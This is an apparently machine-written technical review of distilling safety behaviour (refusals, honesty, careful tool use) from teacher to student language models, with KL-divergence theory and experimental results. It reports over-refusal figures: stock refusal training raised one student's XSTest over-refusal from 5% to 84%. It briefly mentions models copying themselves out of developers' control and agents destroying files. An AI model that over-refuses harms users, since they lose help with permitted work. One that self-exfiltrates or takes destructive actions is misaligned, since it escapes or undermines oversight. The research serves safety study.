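# Transferring Safety Behaviour Between Model Families Through Demonstration Data

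## How one model is trained on another's safe behaviour

Distillation means training one language model to imitate another. Developers mostly use it to give a small, cheap model some of the ability of a large one, but it can also transfer behaviour. Suppose a company has a model that declines to explain how to build a bomb, acknowledges when it lacks an answer and checks before it deletes a file. The company wants a second model, which someone else built from a different starting point, to behave the same way. Copying over the first model's weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine what a model does) would replace the second model instead of changing it, so the company can only use the first model's outputs.

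The model that provides the safe behaviour is called the teacher, and the model trained on it is the student. The demonstration data consists of prompts paired with the teacher's responses, and the student trains on these pairs until it produces similar responses. Developers have to test whether the student also acquires the teacher's refusals, honesty and care, including in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. This is less certain when the models come from different families, because they differ in much besides safety before training starts.

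### From prompts to a trained student

Training starts with a list of prompts. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, took theirs from STAR-41K, a public collection that sorts harmful requests into categories such as harassment, self-harm and privacy violations. They paired seven teacher models with six student models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Developers usually add harmless prompts with ordinary answers so that the student stays helpful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which refusals making up about 5% of the training data were often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

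Next the teacher answers every prompt. Its response may be a bare refusal, or it may include a reasoning trace, the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. Pathmanathan and Huang showed the teacher each prompt with a written safety policy for that category of request, and the teacher reasoned about how the policy applied. They then deleted the policy from the training data, so the student practises this reasoning without seeing the policy. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method. They told the model, in a sentence before the prompt, that the request was harmful and that it should refuse.

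The teacher sometimes gives unsafe responses, so the developer runs its responses through a safety classifier, commonly Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B, and discards those marked unsafe. Lee and colleagues describe one strict rule, in which the developer samples five responses to each prompt and keeps the prompt only if all five pass. If each response has a 0.9 probability of passing, the prompt is kept 59% of the time; at 0.5, it is kept 3% of the time. This rule removes most of the prompts that the teacher answers safely only some of the time, and the student would arguably have learned the most from demonstrations on those prompts.

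The last step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training that raises the probability the student gives to each piece of text in the teacher's responses. Some developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the student writes its own responses and a classifier scores them. Most experiments in this field use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the student's original weights and trains only a small set of added ones. LoRA needs less computing power than full fine-tuning and may also protect abilities that full fine-tuning would damage, so LoRA results may not hold for a company that retrains every weight. Lee and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work.

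### The training loss, KL divergence and perplexity

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the standard loss, the quantity that SFT makes as small as it can:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y)}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta\big(y_t \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big)$$

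Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the teacher's response, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}$ are the tokens before it. The first sum runs over all $N$ pairs in the demonstration data, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, gives to the token. At each position, the student receives the prompt and the teacher's response so far, and the loss is lower when it gives more probability to the teacher's next token. The loss for a token is 0 if the student gives it a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss.

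The formula weights every token equally, so the student learns the teacher's phrasing, layout and reasoning habits along with its refusals. When a response consists of a long reasoning trace and a short answer, most of the terms in the sum come from the trace. The student also learns to continue only the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. Training on the teacher's text in this way is called off-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities, and the objective is different.

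To express how far student and teacher disagree, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they part. It comes out differently depending on which model stands first. With $\pi^*$ for the teacher and $j$ running over the possible next tokens, the forward and reverse versions are:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\sum_j \pi^*(j)\log\frac{\pi^*(j)}{\pi_\theta(j)} \qquad\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)=\sum_j \pi_\theta(j)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(j)}{\pi^*(j)}$$

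In a simple example, a response to a harmful prompt can open only with "Sorry" or "Sure". The teacher assigns these probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student assigns 0.5 to each. The forward KL is then 0.368 and the reverse KL is 0.511. If the student's probability of "Sorry" rises to 1, the reverse KL drops to 0.105, but the forward KL becomes infinite because the student gives zero probability to "Sure", which the teacher sometimes produces. Minimising forward KL therefore pushes the student to cover every response the teacher might produce, while minimising reverse KL allows it to concentrate on the teacher's most likely response.

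Zucchet and Linderman (2026) explain in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that SFT amounts to minimising the forward KL, using samples of text in place of the teacher's actual probabilities. They also prove that a student that cannot match its teacher ends this training more uncertain than the teacher, on average over the training data. The safety filter also changes the target. It removes the "Sure" responses, so the student imitates a teacher that always says "Sorry".

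Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given model. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. In the example, the teacher's text has a perplexity of 2 for the student and 1.38 for the teacher itself. On real safety data, Lee and colleagues found that the student model Qwen3-1.7B had a perplexity of 1.55 on responses it had written itself and 7.35 on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples from a larger teacher. Perplexity also rises when a teacher's writing is more varied, even if the student's predictions match the teacher's. In the example, the student's loss of 0.693 is the sum of the teacher's own unpredictability, 0.325, and the forward KL, 0.368, which measures how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's.

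### What makes two models different families

Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, defines a family as a set of models that share a pretrained ancestor. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, on very large amounts of general text. Most experiments use the word for a developer's whole line of such ancestors, such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma. Families differ in their pretraining data, their tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the weights from which fine-tuning starts, and any training their developers added later.

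Differences in pretraining data, tokenizers, starting weights and later training could each get in the way of a transfer. Pretraining data largely determines what a model knows, so a teacher may confidently state a fact the student never learned, or say "I don't know" about something the student knows well. Tokenizer differences matter less for SFT, because the student's own tokenizer processes the teacher's text, but they complicate any method that compares the two models' probabilities token by token. The starting weights affect safety behaviour directly. Pathmanathan and Huang found that, in students that had already learned to reason about safety, predictions were closer to those of the original model on unsafe responses than on safe ones, which showed that the old behaviour had survived the training. Later training also matters, because a student that has had some safety training already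 has refusals to build on, while a raw pretrained model may not.

Some direct evidence suggests that model family matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a Gemma student and a Qwen student, both trained on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B. The Gemma student lost far more of its earlier abilities. However, the comparison is confounded because the Gemma model had already gone through instruction training, while the Qwen model was a raw base model with fewer instruction-following abilities to lose.

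A model's brand name is a poor guide to its family. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which appear in many of these experiments, are Qwen or Llama models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its own model R1. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) therefore grouped them by ancestor in *TokenPrint*, which compared 32 models. They gave each model 250 factual prompts and measured how much the models' lists of most likely next tokens overlapped, correcting for chance. Pairs with no documented relationship scored 0.17, pairs of a model and its fine-tuned descendant scored 0.33, and pairs that had identical pretraining data but shared no weights scored 0.35. These results suggest that shared data can make two models as similar as shared ancestry does, although each of the two higher scores comes from three pairs and the prompts tested knowledge, not safety.

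A student model trained on a teacher's text stays in its own family. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, built an ancestry test that uses only model weights, and on their benchmarks it separated fine-tuned descendants from distilled models without error. This distinction affects how to read experiments such as that of Lee and colleagues, who describe an exchange of data between Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B as one between families, although the DeepSeek model also started from a Qwen model.

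### Measuring refusals, honesty and careful tool use

Researchers usually measure refusals by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The requests may be plain or may be jailbreaks, prompts that disguise the request or talk the model out of refusing. A low ASR alone proves little, since a model that refuses everything scores zero. Researchers therefore also count over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests. One test, XSTest, has 250 harmless prompts, many of which merely sound dangerous ("How can I kill a Python process?"). When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on stock refusals with a fixed line of reasoning, its ASR on the StrongREJECT benchmark fell from 66% to 12%, but its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 5% to 84%.

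Researchers usually use a classifier to judge which answers are harmful, and often it is the same one that filtered the training data. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard for both tasks, as did Pathmanathan and Huang. Any kind of harm the classifier misses can then enter the training data and go uncounted in the results. Absolute ASR figures are therefore somewhat suspect, though comparisons between students whose training data went through the same filter are less affected. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safer practice, in which the developers trained a model against their own classifier but used two other models to judge the outcome.

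Honesty here means avoiding two failures, stating falsehoods and guessing when ignorant. To measure them, researchers ask the model questions with known answers, along with some that lie outside its knowledge, and record what it gets right, what it gets wrong and what it declines to answer. Câmara, who runs a company that develops language models, points out that accuracy on answered questions alone goes up when a model declines more often. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100. If it answers all 100, it may make as many as 40 false statements. If it answers only the ten easiest, it may score 100%, but it is close to useless. Researchers therefore need to report both the share of questions answered and the share answered falsely.

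Careful tool use concerns agents, which are models that act by issuing commands to software, so a demonstration here is a record of actions. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, wrote 100 tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which an agent could reasonably delete something, archive it or flag it for review. They counted how often the agent's first action, excluding steps that only gathered information, was destructive. In a second setting, where the commands took effect, they counted the episodes that ended with something permanently destroyed. They also added 20 tasks that required deletion to test for excessive caution, as XSTest does for refusals.

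An ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose destruction first on only 1.2% of trials, so the test has almost no room to show a student becoming more careful, though it can show one becoming reckless. Dang and colleagues also trained a control student, whose teacher had learned the same tasks in the same format but with reversible actions. Without such a control, a general effect of fine-tuning could be mistaken for something the teacher passed on.

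### Four tests of reliable transfer

A transfer of safe behaviour is reliable if the student matches the teacher on prompts both like and unlike those in the demonstrations, keeps its other abilities, and still behaves safely after attacks and further training.

Matching the teacher on similar prompts is the easiest of these to check, provided that the teacher is evaluated on the same test, because a student's attack success rate may halve and still be several times the teacher's. Training can already fail at this stage, and a stronger teacher doesn't always help. A much stronger teacher can produce a worse student than a moderately stronger one, a problem researchers call the capacity gap.

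Success on prompts similar to the training examples is weak evidence of how a student will behave on different ones. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics answers that always put the result in a box, then asked it about other subjects. It boxed 10% of those answers. When each training example also stated the rule ("I always put my final answer in" a box), it boxed 94.5%. Boxing is a trivial habit, and replacing the rule with an irrelevant sentence still produced 62.5%, which the researchers could not explain. But the student trained on the bare examples had clearly learned to box mainly mathematics answers, and a student trained on refusals could similarly learn to refuse only one style of harmful request.

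A student should keep abilities such as reasoning, which researchers usually check with mathematics and science questions, as well as its existing good conduct. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares several ways of teaching models to reason. SFT on reasoning traces disturbed existing behaviour the most, with large shifts in when models refused or declined to answer. A developer who checks only the behaviour the demonstrations were meant to teach would miss this damage.

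Jailbreaks are the main form of attack, but further training can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, even when it isn't hostile. Customers routinely fine-tune models for their own purposes. De la Fuente and Conmy took a Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained on responses by Claude, Anthropic's model, to make it less prone to self-interested misbehaviour such as copying itself out of its developer's control. They then trained it further on Qwen's own answers to harmless, unrelated prompts. At the worst point it had lost 88% of the improvement, even as its score on science questions recovered. A version that had first been trained on documents about the intended principles lost 39%. These are single runs, so the exact sizes of these losses are uncertain, but anyone who tested the first model before the further training would have thought the transfer had succeeded.

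## Theory: the size gap and the mismatch between models

Researchers give two main explanations for why a student may imitate its teacher badly. One is the capacity gap, where the teacher is too far ahead for the student to copy. The other is mismatch, where the teacher writes responses that the student would rarely have written. Mismatch can happen whatever the two models' sizes. A developer worried about the capacity gap would choose a moderately strong teacher, or put a model of intermediate size between teacher and student. One worried about mismatch would look for a teacher that writes like the student, and might conclude that the best teacher is the student itself.

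The evidence for the capacity gap comes almost entirely from tests of ability, such as recognising images or solving mathematics problems. The case for mismatch includes a short proof about safety data, but the proof does not cover how safe the student is after training.

### Teacher assistants

*Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2019) studied the size gap in image classifiers. The student had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and its teachers had four, six, eight or ten. The student learned from the correct labels and the probability the teacher gave to every category. Larger teachers were more accurate, but the student's accuracy rose and then fell as its teacher grew.

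They suggest that making the teacher larger has three competing effects. A larger teacher predicts better, which helps the student. But it also computes something more complex, which a small student may be unable to copy. It is also more certain, so it puts nearly all its probability on one category and the student learns less about which categories resemble each other. This last effect matters less for SFT, which doesn't use the teacher's probabilities.

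Their remedy is a teacher assistant, a network of intermediate size that learns from the teacher and then teaches the student. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, the two-layer student scored 70.16% when trained on labels alone, 72.57% when taught directly by the ten-layer teacher, and 73.51% when taught through a four-layer assistant. On the much larger ImageNet collection, with a different type of network, the corresponding scores were 65.20%, 66.60% and 67.36%. Across five comparisons, using an assistant raised scores by 0.33 to 0.94 points over ordinary distillation. Each score is the best test result from 120 trials with different training settings, so the smallest gains could be luck.

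Which assistant was used mattered about as much as whether one was used at all. With a two-layer student and a ten-layer teacher, a four-layer assistant did better than a six-layer one, although six layers is halfway between the two. This was apparently because the four-layer assistant's accuracy was closer to halfway between the student's and the teacher's. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore suggest choosing an assistant by its performance rather than its size.

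*Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) reports that existing methods of filling the gap between teacher and student hardly helped with language models. It proposes enlarging the student in a way that uses more memory but little extra computation. Later researchers kept the intermediate teacher and varied where it came from. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training in stages, with stronger teachers replacing weaker ones as the student improves. The weaker teachers may be earlier versions of the final teacher, cut-down copies of it or smaller models from the same line. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites work on teachers interpolated between two existing models, which tend to produce the best students at an intermediate setting. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) adapts the teacher to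 the student.

### Laws for choosing a teacher

If the best teacher is neither the largest nor the smallest, a developer needs some way to find it without training a student on every candidate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, looked for a rule in two lines of small models, GPT-2 and Pythia, with between 70 million and 2.8 billion weights. They pruned each teacher, removing its least useful parts, to make students of several sizes. They then trained each student half on its teacher's probabilities and half on the actual next token. The best teacher's size $T^*$ was close to a fixed multiple of the student's size $S$:

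$$T^* \approx 2.5\,S$$

They then tried the rule on larger models, using Llama 2 teachers with 7 billion (7B) and 13 billion (13B) weights to make students with 3 billion. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the 13B teacher scored 55.3% and the 7B teacher 46.0%, but the 13B teacher's student scored lower than the 7B teacher's, at 26.8% against 28.5%. Both students were barely above the 25% expected from guessing, since MMLU questions have four options. On DROP, a reading test, the 13B teacher's student scored 18.9% and the 7B teacher's student scored 22.5%, which is better support for the rule.

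Using this rule to choose a teacher from another family would be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues made every student by pruning its own teacher, so a student of a given size had been pruned more heavily if its teacher was larger. Damage from pruning could explain some of the apparent capacity gap. They also suggest that the gap may matter less when the student learns only from text, because text conveys much less about the teacher than the teacher's full probabilities do.

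Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, removed the pruning problem by training students from scratch. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on web text, with teachers both smaller and larger than their students, and used only the teacher's probabilities as the target. They measured each model's loss on ordinary text and fitted this formula to the results:

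$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{\,c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\,\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\,\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

$L_S$ is the student's loss, $L_T$ is the teacher's, $N_S$ is the number of weights in the student, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trained on. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would have reached by training on the text without a teacher. The remaining letters are positive constants. The final bracket shrinks when the student is larger or trains on more tokens, so a student with unlimited size and data would match its teacher's loss.

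The capacity gap arises because $L_T$ appears twice in the formula. When the teacher improves, the first term falls, which lowers the student's loss. But the factor multiplying the final bracket rises, because a better teacher is harder to mimic. Beyond some point the rise outweighs the fall, and improving the teacher further makes the student worse. The formula predicted the measured losses to within about 1%.

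The formula doesn't include the teacher's size, which Busbridge and colleagues found affected the student only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained for longer could therefore be equivalent to a larger one trained for less. They describe the gap as a difference in the ability to learn, which depends on training as well as size. Zhang's linear rule is then a special case in which every teacher has had the most efficient amount of training for its size.

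None of these losses measures safety. Refusals of harmful requests make up a negligible share of web text, so a student's average loss could fall while its refusals improved, worsened or stayed the same. The experiments also concern pretraining, whereas a developer who wants to transfer refusals usually starts with a pretrained student.

### Small students and strong reasoners

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, studied a case closer to safety training, in which finished models learn from a teacher's written reasoning. They trained ten Qwen and Llama students on solutions to problems from a set of 7,500 mathematics questions and averaged each student's scores on five mathematics tests. They compared large teachers with small ones from the same family. Separately, they compared long reasoning from QwQ-32B-Preview, which explores alternatives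 and revisits its work, with concise reasoning from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table shows how many points each student gained or lost with the larger teacher and with the longer reasoning.

| Student | Qwen teachers, 72B minus 3B | Gemma teachers, 27B minus 9B | Llama teachers, 70B minus 8B | Long minus short reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.5 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −1.9 | −1.8 | −0.6 | −3.7 |
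| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.8 | −0.2 | +1.1 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.3 | +1.3 | −0.3 | −3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.6 | −0.9 | +2.7 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +6.6 | +1.4 | +6.8 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 | 0.0 | +1.3 | +3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.0 | +0.5 | +1.1 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +6.5 | +1.8 | +2.0 | +13.7 |
| Llama 70B | +4.3 | +3.4 | +6.7 | +3.8 |

Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap and place the boundary at about 3B. All five students up to 3B did worse with long reasoning, which fits that boundary. The results for teacher size fit it less well. The two smallest students did worse with the larger teacher in all six comparisons, but the three students between 1.5B and 3B did better with it in five of nine. The same pattern appears when teacher and student come from different families, as in the whole Gemma column, though the differences there are mostly smaller.

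Some of these differences depend on very few questions. On one of the five tests, from the AMC competition, each question is worth 2.5 points. Qwen2.5-0.5B got 17.5% on it with the small Qwen teacher and 5% with the large one, a difference of five questions. Averaged over the five tests, that accounts for 2.5 of the 3.5 points in the table.

To close the gap, Li and colleagues used a method they call Mix Distillation, which mixes one part of the harder data with four parts of the easier. Qwen2.5-3B scored 40.3% after training on long reasoning alone, 43.4% on short reasoning alone and 45.9% on the mixture. Mixing large-teacher and small-teacher solutions produced 45.8%, compared with 39.7% for large-teacher solutions alone and 39.4% for small-teacher solutions alone. Llama-3.2-3B also improved, by about two points over the better single source. The gap was smaller in a student that already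 specialised in mathematics and larger in raw base models, so subject knowledge and earlier training seem to matter as well as size.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, reran these experiments with Li's code and data and also measured the students' scores before training. In most cases training had made the student worse, so the earlier comparison of large and small teachers had largely measured how much each one lowered the student's scores. They also found that a published remedy for the gap, evidently Mix Distillation, had seemed to work mainly because its training settings involved fewer updates to the student's weights.

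Kajitsuka and colleagues also objected to two features of Li and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues kept only the problems that both teachers had solved, which isolates the effect of the reasoning but removes the additional correct solutions a stronger teacher would provide. Some of their students were also larger than the teacher, whereas developers normally use distillation to train smaller models. Kajitsuka and colleagues dropped both features and chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles such as sorting words, on which teachers outscored untrained students by more than 30 points on average. Under these conditions, training usually helped the students.

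There were still some signs of a capacity gap. In the comparison of 14B and 72B teachers, the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher on eight of the 11 tasks where training helped. In the comparison of short and long reasoning, only two of ten tasks showed signs of a gap. Most of these results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task, and when the researchers repeated four tasks three times, no capacity gap appeared consistently across the repeats. On the two tasks where the teachers differed most, the stronger teacher's students did as well or better at every size. The researchers reached the same conclusion with Gemma teachers and Qwen students.

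The stronger teacher's advantage on those two tasks came largely from supplying 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct examples. When the researchers gave both teachers' students the same amount of data, most of the advantage disappeared. A safety filter similarly drops the difficult jailbreaks that a weak teacher answers unsafely, so a stronger teacher may help mostly because its safe answers keep those prompts in the data.

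### What the capacity gap predicts for refusals

A refusal can be very short, so even a small model can produce one. Lee and colleagues' 0.6B student easily learned stock refusals, but not when to use them. If the capacity gap affects safety, it should therefore affect how well the student distinguishes disguised harmful requests from harmless ones, and how well it reasons before deciding. Bare refusals should depend much less on the teacher's size.

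Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EASE*, came closest to testing this directly. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on safety reasoning from several teachers, using 10,000 jailbreak prompts, and measured its ASR on 250 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests. Reasoning models made better teachers than ordinary ones, and smaller reasoning models made better teachers than larger ones, but only down to a certain size. DeepSeek's 7B distilled model sometimes gave harmful responses, and its student did significantly worse even after the researchers filtered those responses out. Their filter judged only the final answer, so poor reasoning could still get through.

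The capacity gap predicts this pattern, in which a mid-sized teacher works best. The evidence is weak because it comes from one student and 250 prompts. With that many prompts, the standard error at an ASR of 10% is about two points. The student and the 14B teacher that Shi and colleagues chose also both descend from Qwen models, so shared ancestry may have helped.

They also credit the smaller teacher for their method's advantage over deliberative alignment, the policy-based training that Pathmanathan and Huang studied. On the full WildJailbreak test, the same student had an ASR of 6.9% with their method and 11.7% with deliberative alignment. But their method adds a second round of training on WildJailbreak prompts that the student had failed, which could produce that advantage with any teacher. On DAN, a different set of jailbreaks, their method did slightly worse, with an ASR of 3.5% against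 2.2% for deliberative alignment.

No published work appears to have tested a teacher assistant on refusals. An assistant might make safety reasoning easier for a small student to follow, but it also adds a stage at which safe behaviour can be lost. If the assistant refuses 90% of the harmful requests that the teacher refuses, and the student refuses 90% of those, the student refuses only 81% of the requests that the teacher refused. Filtering out the assistant's unsafe responses would keep the student from training on them, but it would also remove every prompt that the assistant never answered safely.

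### Mismatch and the closest safe target

In the experiments on teacher size, more capable teachers were usually also less similar to the student. Busbridge and colleagues found that the KL divergence between teacher and student grew as the teacher improved. Li and colleagues found that the tokens that shifted most in the student's predictions after training were mainly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But". *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compares many pairs of models and finds that teachers with 671B and 235B parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B. Teachers from distant families, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS, often did badly as well. No simple rule based on size or family predicted which pairs would work.

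Lee and colleagues provide a way to express mismatch separately from size. Take one prompt and let $p$ be the original student's distribution over complete responses. A safety filter accepts some responses, which form the set $S$, and rejects the others. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the student's response passes. If the developer samples from the student and keeps what passes, the result is the student's own filtered distribution, $p^+$:

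$$\alpha=\sum_{y\in S}p(y), \qquad\qquad p^+(y)=\frac{p(y)}{\alpha}\ \text{ for } y \in S$$

Now let $r$ be any distribution that contains only accepted responses, such as a teacher's responses after filtering. This is the target that SFT pushes the student towards. To find its distance from the original student, replace $p(y)$ with $\alpha\,p^+(y)$ in the definition of KL divergence and separate the logarithm:

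$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p)=\sum_{y\in S} r(y)\log\frac{r(y)}{\alpha\,p^+(y)}=-\log\alpha+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

The term $-\log\alpha$ is how far the student must move to give only accepted responses, and it is the same for every target. The other term is never negative, and it is zero only when $r$ equals $p^+$. The student's own filtered distribution is therefore the closest safe target to the original student, and any other safe target is farther away by the size of this second term.

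For example, suppose a student complies with a harmful request with probability 0.90, refuses in wording A with probability 0.08 and refuses in wording B with probability 0.02. The filter accepts both refusals, so $\alpha$ is 0.10. The student's own filtered distribution has 80% of refusals in wording A and 20% in B, and its cost is $-\log 0.10$, or 2.30 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). A teacher that always refuses, 10% of the time in A and 90% in B, adds

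$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.8}+0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.2}=1.15 \text{ nats}$$

for a total of 3.45. Both targets contain nothing but refusals. The extra 1.15 nats comes entirely from the wording.

This calculation doesn't depend on the number of weights in either model. A teacher a thousand times larger than the student would add no excess if it split its refusals 80 to 20, and a teacher the same size as the student would add 1.15 nats if it split them 10 to 90. Lee and colleagues point out that matching the models' sizes therefore can't remove the mismatch. When they exchanged data between two students of similar size, both students lost some reasoning ability.

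Real responses can be worded in more than two ways, and the divergence between whole responses is the sum of the average divergences at each token. An average difference of 0.01 nats per token would add up to little in a short refusal but to about 3 nats over 300 tokens. After deliberative alignment, Shi and colleagues' 1.5B student wrote 308 tokens on average in response to the plainly harmful prompts in StrongREJECT, compared with 24 after training on bare refusals. Mismatch, like the capacity gap, should therefore matter more for safety reasoning than for refusals alone.

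### From the target to the trained student

The derivation so far concerns the target, which training may not reach. Lee and colleagues show that if the KL divergence from the target to the trained student is $\delta$, the probability that the student gives a response the filter rejects is at most $1-e^{-\delta}$. If $\delta$ is 0.05, at most 4.9% of its responses to the prompt fail the filter. The bound holds whether the filtered responses come from a teacher or from the student itself, so a student that learns its teacher's target well will be safe by the filter's standard, even if the target was unfamiliar at first.

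The two targets differ in what the student may learn before reaching them. In the example, $\delta$ starts at 2.30 for the student's own target, and any reduction guarantees that the student refuses more often than before. For the teacher's target, $\delta$ starts at 3.45. The student could reduce this to 2.30 by shifting its refusals from wording A to wording B, so that A has probability 0.01 and B has 0.09. It would then use the teacher's phrasing but still comply 90% of the time, making it no safer. Training would normally change both the phrasing and the refusal rate, but the example shows that a falling loss can be misleading when the teacher comes from another family.

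Sampling from the student has a practical drawback, since in the example nine responses out of ten fail the filter. This is why Lee and colleagues' method, ThinkSafe, puts an instruction to refuse before harmful prompts. The instruction makes refusals more common, but it may also change their wording, so the resulting target is no longer guaranteed to be the closest. Their theorem compares ThinkSafe's average divergence from the original student, $K_{\mathrm{TS}}$, with that of a teacher's filtered data, $K_T$:

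$$K_T-K_{\mathrm{TS}}=(1-\lambda)\,G_b+\lambda\,G_h-\lambda H$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of harmful prompts, $G_b$ and $G_h$ are the teacher's average excess on harmless and harmful prompts, and $H$ is the excess that the instruction causes. ThinkSafe adds no excess on harmless prompts, because the student answers those without the instruction. ThinkSafe's data is closer to the original student than the teacher's data is whenever the right-hand side is positive.

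Suppose that, with the instruction, the student in the example complies with probability 0.10 and refuses in each wording with probability 0.45. Nine responses in ten pass the filter. The filtered target is half A and half B, which adds 0.22 nats, much less than the teacher's 1.15. But another teacher that split its refusals 75 to 25 would add only 0.007 nats, and on this prompt its data would be closer to the student than ThinkSafe's. The advantage of self-generated data therefore depends on the teacher and the instruction.

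Lee and colleagues also give an upper limit on $H$ that depends on how unevenly the instruction raises the probabilities of accepted responses. In the example, the instruction multiplies the probability of wording A by 5.6 and that of wording B by 22.5. Let $V$ be the variance of these multipliers divided by the square of their mean, both calculated under $p^+$. The excess on a prompt is then at most $\log(1+V)$, which is 0.45 nats in the example, twice the actual figure. If the instruction multiplied the probability of every accepted response by the same amount, $V$ and the excess would both be zero.

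For harmless prompts, the theory limits how much the student's accuracy can change, but the limit is too loose to show that a particular student has kept its reasoning ability. If the filter accepts 98% of the student's ordinary answers, the accuracy of the filtered answers can differ from the original accuracy by at most two percentage points. The trained student's accuracy may differ by up to a further $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, which is ten points even when $\delta$ is only 0.02.

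### Why the closest target may not be the best

The original student is at zero distance from itself, yet in the example it complies with nine out of ten harmful requests. Divergence measures how much the student must change to match the training data, and Lee and colleagues say that low divergence does not determine how the student performs after training. All the safety in the target comes from the filter. If the filter wrongly accepts a certain kind of harmful answer, the student's own filtered data will preserve that kind of answer in the student's usual proportions.

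The calculation also penalizes every departure from the old student, including improvements. Suppose wording A is a curt refusal and wording B also directs a suicidal user to a crisis line. The developer would want more of B and would accept the teacher's extra 1.15 nats to get it. Similarly, a teacher's explanation of why a disguised request is harmful may be unfamiliar to the student because the student has never worked it out, which would be a good reason to train on it.

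The proof applies to any filter that accepts or rejects responses, so it is also relevant to honesty and tool use. Suppose a filter accepts correct answers and admissions of ignorance. On a question the student can't answer, most of its own accepted responses would be admissions. A teacher that knows the answer would mostly give it, and training on those responses could teach the student to state things it doesn't know. In this case the closest target, the student's own accepted responses, is probably also the better one. If the student is an agent that always deletes files without checking, the closest target may be useless, because the student's own records contain no careful behaviour to select.

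A student that never responds safely has the same problem with refusals. The value of $-\log\alpha$ is 2.30 nats when one response in ten passes the filter, 6.9 when one in a thousand does, and 13.8 when one in a million does. If no response can pass, the value is infinite and $p^+$ doesn't exist. Language models rarely give any response a probability of exactly zero, but at one in a million a developer would need about a million samples to find a single safe one. Instructing the student to refuse can help only if it can already detect harm and refuse when told to. Lee and colleagues assume that earlier safety training gave the student this ability, and they warn that base models may lack it. A developer who starts from a model without it needs safe responses from another source, such as human writers or another model, and has to accept some mismatch.

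## Refusals: experiments that vary the teacher and the student

In the first experiments on refusals, the students were raw pretrained models with hardly any safety behaviour to lose, and training on responses from another company's model made them safer. Later experiments mostly used students whose developers had already taught them to refuse. Some of these students became much safer, while others gave more harmful answers after training on a safer model's refusals.

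### Early experiments with raw models

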